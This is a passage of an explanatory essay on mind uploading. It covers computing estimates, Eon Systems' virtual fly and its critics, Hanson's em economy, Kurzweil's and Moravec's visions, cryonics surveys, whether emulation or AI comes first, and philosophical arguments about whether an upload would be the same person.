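The estimates differ by a factor of 10²⁸ because each more detailed level of simulation has more parts, and those parts change faster. A spiking network with 10¹⁵ synapses, updated a thousand times a second, needs about 10¹⁸ operations per second. If each neuron has to be divided into many pieces, each with several kinds of ion channel, the figure rises to around 10²². Simulating single molecules takes far more operations still, because they are vastly more numerous than synapses and change much faster.

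The dates are much closer together than the amounts of computing because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed exponential progress. In their table, the computing power a million dollars buys grows tenfold about every 3.7 years, so needing a thousand times more delays emulation by only 11 years. This projection was too optimistic. Frontier, the first publicly ranked supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

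The last row may never be practical. Even at the theoretical minimum energy for an ordinary computer at room temperature, 10⁴³ operations per second would use over 100,000 times the power the Earth receives in sunlight. If the brain's work depends on the random behaviour of every molecule, Chalmers's second premise is probably false for ordinary computers.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is some intermediate level at which a model of the brain automatically reproduces its higher functions, without simulating the levels below. Computers can be emulated this way. An emulator of an old games console has to reproduce what the console's processor does to the numbers in memory, but not how electrons move through its wires.

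If fairly simple neuron models are enough, computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern AI chip can manage. But the simulation would also need one to two terabytes of memory, as much as four to seven such chips have, and the chips would have to exchange signals fast enough to stay in sync. Other groups have run models with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without the wiring of any actual person's brain.

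An emulation could also run slowly. At a thousandth of the brain's speed, it would need only a thousandth of the operations per second, but a day's work would take almost three years.

### Giving the model a body

A brain has to receive signals from the senses and send signals to muscles, so the last stage connects the model to a virtual or robotic body. Researchers have to decide which neurons a touch on the leg should activate, and how much force a muscle should produce when its neuron fires. A mistake in this connection can make a good brain model useless, but a well-made connection can also hide the faults of a bad model.

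Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, attracted much attention in March 2026 with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, as announcing "We've uploaded a fruit fly". According to Futurism, the company hopes to emulate a mouse brain next and eventually a human one.

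The company's own technical account is more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined parts that others had already published. The brain is the 2024 model by Shiu, who now works at Eon, with about 140,000 neurons. The body has 87 joints and comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program does four things:

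- It converts events in the virtual world, such as dust on an antenna, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.
- It calculates how that activity spreads through the brain model.
- It reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom".
- It moves the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

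Separate control programs, which engineers had trained to imitate how real flies walk, turn the brain model's instructions into movement. The brain model therefore decides when the fly turns but not how it moves its legs. Eon compares this with predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. A real fly has over a thousand command neurons, but Eon uses only a few, and the team manually set how strongly each one affects the body.

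The company also says that the fly's visual system runs but has little effect on its behaviour, and that learning, hunger and hormones are mostly missing. Eon doesn't regard the project as proof that a fly's wiring is enough to produce all its behaviour. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

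### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a realistic walk proves little. They connected the same kind of virtual fly body to a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons, randomly assigning readings from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons. A separate artificial network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs.

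The result, which the team called a "digital sphinx", walked very much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more neurons to control its legs than a worm has in its whole body. All the learning happened in the added network, so the worm's wiring contributed nothing specific to worms or flies. The team thinks a randomly wired network would have done just as well.

The sphinx shows that a lifelike walk is not evidence of an emulated brain. This applies to Eon's walking, which also comes from trained control programs. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

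That objection is weaker for grooming and feeding. For these behaviors, Eon used particular neurons whose roles biologists had already identified, and the signal had to travel through the real wiring to reach them. A good test would be to scramble the connections and see whether dust on the antennae still led to grooming. If it did, the connectome would be contributing nothing. But Shiu's model had already reproduced both responses in 2024 without a body, so the video added less evidence than viewers probably assumed.

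The male fly's connectome set off a wave of similar projects in September, in which fly brains apparently played video games and traded cryptocurrency. Mineault examined the projects with available code and found that most had no complete loop from the senses to movement. One developer, whose fly plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, said that it had learned a single track and couldn't play others, and it hardly used what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or changed the connection strengths until the fly did what its maker wanted. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

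The new map does give researchers a better starting point, because it includes the nerve cord, which carries the brain's commands to the legs. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, a paper from October, avoids the sphinx problem by leaving out the training. *The cyborg fly* (November 2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineers supply the parts that move the body, but that coordination still needs stand-ins.

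Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, calls for agreed criteria of success in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Zanichelli and colleagues want models to be tested with controlled interventions as well as on their behaviour. For instance, researchers could switch off the same neuron in a living fly and in its model, and compare what happens. To test an upload of a *particular* fly, they could train the fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain and check whether the emulation also avoids the smell. No current model could pass this test, because none contains what an individual fly has learned.

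### Whether emulation leads beyond the human level

If researchers eventually pass such tests with an emulation of a human brain, they would have strong AI. But a more accurate emulation isn't a more intelligent one, so Chalmers thinks they would need another method to go beyond the human level.

Emulations could still help people find that method. A thousand copies of one good researcher, each running ten times as fast as a brain, would do 10,000 years of work every year. If simulating the brain at the level of spiking neurons were detailed enough, running all the copies would take about 10²² operations per second. Chalmers also suggests that scientists could study emulated brains to learn how thinking works, and then use what they learned to build a different kind of AI.

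His remaining suggestion is to modify the emulations to make them more intelligent. Here the lack of a theory becomes a disadvantage, because researchers who can copy a brain without understanding it wouldn't know how to improve it. But they could experiment on an emulation in ways they couldn't on a living brain. They could save a copy, add neurons to one region or change how quickly its synapses adapt, and return to the saved copy if the change did harm. If one change in a hundred helped a little, they could keep it and build on it.

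Progress in improving emulations might be slow, because it can take months to find out whether a mind has become better at learning. If emulations are conscious, each failed change might also damage a person. Humans could do all of this work, in which case even AI beyond the human level would arrive without self-improvement. If emulated scientists did it instead, and each improved group worked on the next, it would become recursive self-improvement.

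## Where futurist writers place mind uploading

Some writers expect uploading to cause the singularity, while others expect it to result from the singularity or to be unrelated to it. Robin Hanson describes a world in which uploads transform the economy before anyone builds strong AI by other means. Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI once it is good enough. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers treat uploading as a way for people to keep up with machines. An older proposal, from 1971, presents uploading as a remedy for death and does not depend on a singularity.

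### Workers who can copy themselves

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that designing an intelligent machine from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers would then match the brain's power long before anyone could program a mind. Copying a brain would avoid that difficulty because it requires no theory of how the whole brain works.

An upload without senses would probably go mad, so the first ones would need at least crude eyes or ears, and fingers. With these they could write novels or do mathematics, and better bodies would let them do most other jobs. Since uploads could earn money, investors would pay to create them.

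Copying uploads would change the economy most. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions, her job or her spouse. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy might even be willing to borrow the money for its own brain and body and repay it from its wages. If she keeps accepting such offers, wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest she would accept. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs, and her copies become a large share of all contract lawyers.

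Total wealth would rise even as wages fell. Hanson mentions a standard type of economic model in which output is a product of powers of labour and capital, for example:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers. If copying makes L a thousand times as large and K stays the same, output rises a hundredfold. In this model workers always receive two-thirds of output, so a thousand times as many workers share a hundred times as much pay, and each gets a tenth of the old wage. The owners of capital get a hundred times as much as before. Someone who used to earn $20,000 in wages would now earn $2,000, and someone who also had $10,000 from investments would now get $1 million from them.

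Hanson therefore advises people to spread their wealth over many kinds of investment, and suggests letting them sell part of their future wages. He would rather governments taxed uploads than banned them, although he notes that such a tax would move money from the poor to the relatively rich. All this assumes that uploads respect human property, which he thinks is more likely if they live and work among ordinary people. He also warns against treating uploads as property.

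Uploads could also run faster than people. Hanson calculates that, with molecular-scale mechanical computers, an upload with a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could move and think roughly 260 times as fast as a person. At first the extra speed might not be worth its cost, because a fast upload would spend much of its time waiting for slower colleagues. It would become worthwhile once whole communities of uploads ran at the same speed.

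Employers might also want to edit uploads. They could apply the equivalent of a drug or torture to a saved copy, and return to the same starting point whenever they disliked the result. Hanson doesn't recommend this and suspects it would be unnecessary. Lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard or short, and after many rounds of copying, most uploads would be copies of those few. They might not even fear death if an earlier copy survived. Hanson compares such a death to getting too drunk to remember a party, because the upload would lose only its experiences after the last copy was made.

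By 2016 Hanson had expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em*. He calls the uploads "ems" and expects them to take over most human jobs, perhaps within a century. He thinks the world economy might then double every few weeks. Growth could be this fast because factories would make workers as well as machines. If a factory and its staff can make another factory and staff in a month, the economy can double every month. This would be a singularity in Hanson's sense, a jump to a much faster steady growth rate, even if no upload were more intelligent than the person it came from.

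A review on Econlib (2016) accepts the technology for the sake of argument but says the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. The argument about wages is more secure than the details of em life because it assumes only that copies are cheap, that a few capable people agree to make them, and that nothing else does the same work for less, though this last assumption has become doubtful.

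### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expects accelerating progress to make uploading possible after human-level AI, which he dates to 2029, and before the singularity, which he dates to 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he called the end of the 2030s a conservative estimate for successful uploading. In his 2024 book, he describes the singularity itself as the merger of people with AI.

Brain research also comes at the start of his account. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* groups him with the speakers who expected AI to come from brain emulation rather than from-scratch design. Scientists would learn how the brain works, use that knowledge to build AI, and then use the AI to extend people's brains.

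The merger could happen without a distinct moment of uploading. Suppose a person adds artificial neurons that match the brain's capacity, then doubles the artificial capacity every year. After ten years, the biological brain makes up about a thousandth of the total capacity. When it finally dies, Kurzweil can say that the person has lost only a tiny part of their mind, but a critic can reply that this part may have been the only conscious one.

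This is also a different technical project from brain emulation, because the new neurons add abilities and don't have to reproduce what the old ones did. But for the person to outlive the brain, the artificial part must eventually take over the brain's memories and habits, which involves many of the same unsolved problems as emulation.

### Moravec's surgeon

Moravec described a more deliberate method in 1979 and again in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he called it "transmigration". In the book, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull, scans a thin layer of brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and the program. Once the patient is satisfied that the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty, the mind runs on a computer,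 and the patient gets a new body.

The button would expose an inaccurate program, but it couldn't show that an accurate one is conscious. If the program sends exactly the same signals as the tissue, the rest of the brain will respond in the same way, and the patient will report no difference even if there is one.

Moravec wanted people to have the option of uploading because he expected machines to overtake them. In *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection of essays on uploading, Blackford and Broderick (2014) quote his prediction that human bodies will "play a rapidly diminishing role" as culture passes to machines. He thought people would refuse to let their own "artificial progeny" replace them, and would become machines instead. Chalmers reasons similarly that to match the speed and capacity of artificial systems, we will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely".

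Uploading is only the first step towards that goal. A faithful upload on a faster computer thinks faster than the original person but no better. To keep up with a superintelligence, it would have to redesign its own mind, perhaps until nothing of the human design was left. Chalmers thinks a person could survive this if the changes came one part at a time and each left the mind recognisably continuous with what it was before. But a person who changes that much may no longer care about their original reasons for wanting to keep up.

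### A remedy for death

In 1971, 22 years before Vinge's paper on the singularity, George Martin, who studied the biology of ageing at the University of Washington, published a short proposal called *On Immortality: An Interim Solution*. He suggested preserving the brains of dying people at very low temperature until engineers could read out their contents and transfer them to computers. The plan doesn't depend on fast progress, because a frozen brain hardly changes and engineers could take three centuries to learn how to read it.

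The cryonics movement, which stores bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them, has kept uploading as an option. Its practitioners now often use the term "biostasis", which also covers chemical preservation. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 current or former practitioners, most of them researchers, in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*.

The survey asked how likely it was that each of three methods could ever revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. The average answer was 62% for whole brain emulation, 53% for machines that rebuild the body molecule by molecule, and 23% for repairing the cells. Emulation has an advantage because it needs only the information in a brain and doesn't require the brain to work again. Fifteen of the 22 respondents expected emulation to be available first, though one of them said so only for people preserved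 before 2025.

McKenzie and colleagues told respondents to assume that the storage organisations had survived and that technology had advanced as far as it needed to, so these numbers aren't the odds that a customer will wake up. The researchers also point out that people who work in the field are likely to be optimistic about it. Even so, most respondents thought that the wiring of a cooled brain would probably become untraceable between a few hours and a few days after the heart stops. Future technology may therefore be unable to help someone whose body isn't found for a week.

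Chalmers hopes that an intelligence explosion would produce the "extraordinary technology" that reviving a damaged brain might require. He also suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct people who leave no brain behind, using medical scans, videos, writings and the memories of others. This form of life extension probably needs a singularity, because no ordinary engineer could infer a mind from such records. Chalmers says his own strategy is to write about AI and uploading, which might encourage our successors to reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

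### Whether emulation or AI comes first

Hanson's forecast requires emulation to arrive before cheap human-level AI. When presenting *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years of experience how far their fields had come in that time. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

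The main objection is that emulation research would produce AI along the way. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* draws an analogy with flying machines in 1900. Someone trying to build a mechanical bird would learn how wings work and could then build an aeroplane, which is much simpler. Similarly, someone trying to copy a brain would learn some of its methods and could then build a "neuromorphic" AI, which works on the brain's principles without copying any particular brain. Participants at a 2011 workshop put an 85% probability on neuromorphic AI arriving before whole brain emulation.

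Nick Bostrom agreed. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and that a crude emulation would probably come before a faithful one.

*What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop, includes the objection that knowing how neurons work doesn't tell anyone how to build a mind from them, just as knowing how transistors work doesn't tell anyone how to build a mind from transistors. Another contributor replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together. The reply seems stronger, because an emulation fails if it lacks one essential detail, whereas an AI designer can take a single useful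 trick from the brain and ignore the rest.

The order matters partly because the bigger change might follow emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains that a world of emulations could later have a second transition, to AI that doesn't copy human brains. Bostrom thinks this transition should be less explosive than going straight from today's world to such AI. The emulations would already be numerous and fast, so new AI would have less of a lead over them and should be easier to control. The group that led in emulation might also have time to develop AI without much competition.

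On the other hand, developing emulations first would put humanity through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulations might not inherit human values accurately, and human values aren't always admirable. Modified emulations would also be harder to predict. Bostrom thinks this order would probably make the first transition safer, but he isn't sure it would reduce the total risk.

Opinion among people concerned with AI safety seems to have changed quickly. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. The best guess at the 2011 workshop was that humanity should *not* speed up emulation research. The deciding consideration was that such research would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner.

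One argument for emulation is that fast uploads could spend thousands of subjective years working out how to make AI safe. A contributor to the online discussion objects that people racing to build AI would get the same extra time. The extra years help only if careful researchers control most of the uploads, or if the race is close enough for a small advantage to decide it.

### The order in 2026

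So far, AI has advanced without emulation. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude writes most of the company's code, while nobody has emulated even a fly. The rate of progress that researchers reported to Hanson has been a very poor guide. According to AISafety.info, he still expected in 2024 that emulations would arrive before other cheap AGI. The same page gives 2064 as Anders Sandberg's median date for emulation technology, about three decades after many current forecasts for strong AI.

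Other experts mostly expect AI to come first too. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise for their views on computers that have subjective experiences. The respondents thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle. But they expected the first conscious computers to be AI systems produced by machine learning, and 89% thought such minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI.

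Some emulation researchers have responded by trying to work faster. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* asked whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough for software based on human brains to help reduce the danger from AI. No mammal's brain has been mapped yet, so this looks feasible only if strong AI takes much longer to arrive than most forecasts suggest.

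The 2011 workshop therefore seems to have been right about the order, though its reason is less certain. The artificial neural networks behind today's AI take a basic idea from the brain, but that idea is decades older than any attempt at whole brain emulation. Their recent progress has come mainly from more computing power, more data and better training methods.

Hanson's economic argument also applies to AI systems, because their owners can copy them and run them fast. It may apply even more strongly to them, because an upload needs a wage that makes its life seem worth living, while an AI system without desires costs only its hardware and electricity. In any job that such a system does as well as a person, competition would push pay down towards that cost.

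If strong AI comes first, an uploaded lawyer would compete with cheaper software, and investors would have much less reason to pay to upload her. Kurzweil's order, with AI first and uploading later, then looks the most likely of those proposed. AI already helps scientists trace neurons, and better AI could help with the other steps in uploading. But people would have to want uploading for their own sake, and whether it would benefit them depends on whether they would survive it.

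### Whether the upload would be you

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who replies to Chalmers in *Intelligence Unbound*, doubts that an upload would be conscious. He thinks consciousness is a biological process, like photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every chemical step of photosynthesis without producing any sugar.

Chalmers accepts that some properties don't survive simulation, such as the wetness of a rainstorm. But a simulated computer is still a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts affect one another. The disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Chalmers supports the second view with his argument about replacing neurons one at a time. He adds that nobody knows how a brain produces consciousness either, so not knowing how silicon could do it is no special reason to rule it out.

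Even if the upload is conscious, it may be somebody else. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do the same job. Hardly anyone would say Dave had died after the first month. If the system each month is the same person as the month before, then the fully artificial system after 100 months is still Dave. The process could also take a hundred hours or a hundred seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it's hard to see why he would die if the replacement happened all at once, as in destructive uploading.

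One of two ways to break this chain is to say that survival comes in degrees. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but taking enough grains does not, and Dave might disappear gradually in the same way. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so the same reasoning might imply that we are all slowly dying through ordinary metabolism.

The other reply is that the intermediate stages matter. Most people would say that a ship is still the same ship after sailors replace its planks one by one over many years, but that an exact replica built in one go is a new ship. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply, and it allows gradual uploading to be safe and sudden uploading to be fatal.

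The philosopher Susan Schneider agrees that the mind has a computational basis but denies that a person can survive by being scanned and copied. She argues that ordinary physical objects don't leap from one place to another and can't be in two places at once. If technicians scan a brain in Zurich and start the program in Tokyo, she would say that a copy has appeared in Tokyo and the original has died in Zurich. Her point about leaping has less force against a gradual process that replaces each neuron where it is, but it does apply to scanning the sliced brain of a cryonics patient.

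Chalmers describes two ways to defend the view that a person survives uploading. On a *closest-continuer* theory, a person survives as whatever later being is most closely connected to them. If the original brain is still alive, the person is the one with that brain, but if it's gone, the person is the upload. Oddly, this means that whether the Tokyo program is Dave depends on what happens to a body in Zurich. Chalmers prefers the second defence, which compares uploading to fission, an imaginary case in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies and both go on living. Neither of the resulting people can be identical to the original person, because they are different from each other, but the original might survive as both in the sense that people care about.

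The neuroscience researcher Michael Cerullo has developed a similar view, called branching identity. He argues that a person's psychological identity can split, and that every branch is a genuine continuation of the person. On this view, if ten computers run Dave's mind, all ten copies are really Dave.

This removes the puzzle about copies but leaves a practical problem. Suppose a scanner records Dave's brain without harming it, and the upload starts running. An hour later, a technician tells the biological Dave that he can now safely accept a lethal injection. He has had an hour of experiences that the upload lacks, so he is a separate branch, which the injection would end. Believing that another Dave will carry on gives him little reason to agree. On Cerullo's view, destructive uploading is safest if the original has no experiences after the scan.

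Surveys show that people are divided over whether someone would survive being copied. They have mostly asked about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. In 2009, according to Chalmers, 38% of 931 professional philosophers leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. Survival led by 67% to 22% among those who thought that identity depends on psychological continuity, while death led by 70% to 12% among those who thought it depends on the body or brain.

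A later survey, which McKenzie and colleagues cite, found that 40% of philosophers favoured death and 35% survival. When asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54% called it death and 27% called it survival. The extra pessimism makes sense, because an upload must not only be the same person but also be conscious in a new material.

People with more at stake are more hopeful. McKenzie and colleagues report that about half of the cryonicists in another survey thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Among the 22 biostasis practitioners, 73% at least leaned towards calling emulation a genuine revival, and 23% leaned the other way. Cerullo was one of the survey's organisers. These numbers probably reflect who chooses to work in the field, since the practitioners have no more evidence about survival than philosophers do.

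Chalmers predicts that doubts would fade once people had friends and relatives who had gradually uploaded and seemed unchanged. This is a good prediction about opinion, but it wouldn't settle whether uploads survive, because every upload would insist that it had survived, whether or not it had. His advice to upload gradually is still sensible, because most arguments that a person would survive sudden uploading also apply to gradual uploading, but not the reverse.

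### Why Hanson needs no answer

Hanson mentions but does not pursue the question of whether an upload would feel anything, because the economy he describes depends only on what uploads do. An upload with no inner life could still write a valid contract, and a copy of a worker could do that worker's job even if it were not really the same person.

Many people would refuse a procedure that they regarded as suicide, but his scenario needs very few volunteers because uploads can be copied. He suggests that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. Some of the first might be cryonics patients, if researchers could more easily get legal permission to experiment on their brains.

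Broderick, one of the editors of *Intelligence Unbound*, argues in the book that the philosophical question of whether a person survives uploading is in practice "moot". People who believe they will survive will buy the service, and their uploads, who share their memories and outlook, will have little reason to regret it. Only the believers would then multiply. Hanson expects a similar process to spread a relaxed attitude to the deaths of individual copies.

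The other writers have more to lose. Suppose that Schneider is right, and that an upload is a conscious person but a different one.

| Whose plan | What uploading is for | What happens if the upload is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Cheap workers whom anyone can copy | Wages and growth stay as he predicts |
| Kurzweil | Greater intelligence through a merger with AI | The person may die with the biological brain, however small a part of the whole it has become |
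| Moravec and Chalmers | Keeping up with machines | The uploads keep up, but the people who wanted to are dead, unless gradual replacement saves them |
| Martin and the cryonics movement | Escaping death | The patient stays dead, and somebody with the patient's memories wakes up |

Whether Hanson's future would be good depends partly on whether uploads are conscious. He argues that poor copies are better off for having existed, as children in large families might be. But if uploads feel nothing, the billions of extra copies can neither benefit from existing nor suffer.

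### Uploading and the singularity without each other

Mind uploading could work without an intelligence explosion, a jump in economic growth or any mind greater than ours. In a hypothetical 2140, a hospital begins to upload dying patients. Each scan takes a year, and the computer that runs the result costs as much as a large house. Uploaded patients think at ordinary human speed, and the law allows only one running copy of each. Governments have kept AI at about the human level, and the world economy still doubles about every fifteen years. After a few decades, a hundred thousand people live in computers and visit their grandchildren by video.

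A singularity in Good's, Vinge's and Chalmers's senses could happen without mind uploading. In 2035, for example, AI systems that did not come from brain scans might begin to design their own successors without human help, and within three years far exceed people in nearly every domain. If asked to upload a dying mathematician, they might find that her memories depend on molecular details that every possible scanner destroys before it can record them, though they might be able to cure her illness instead. Everyone who was human before the singularity would still be living in a biological body.
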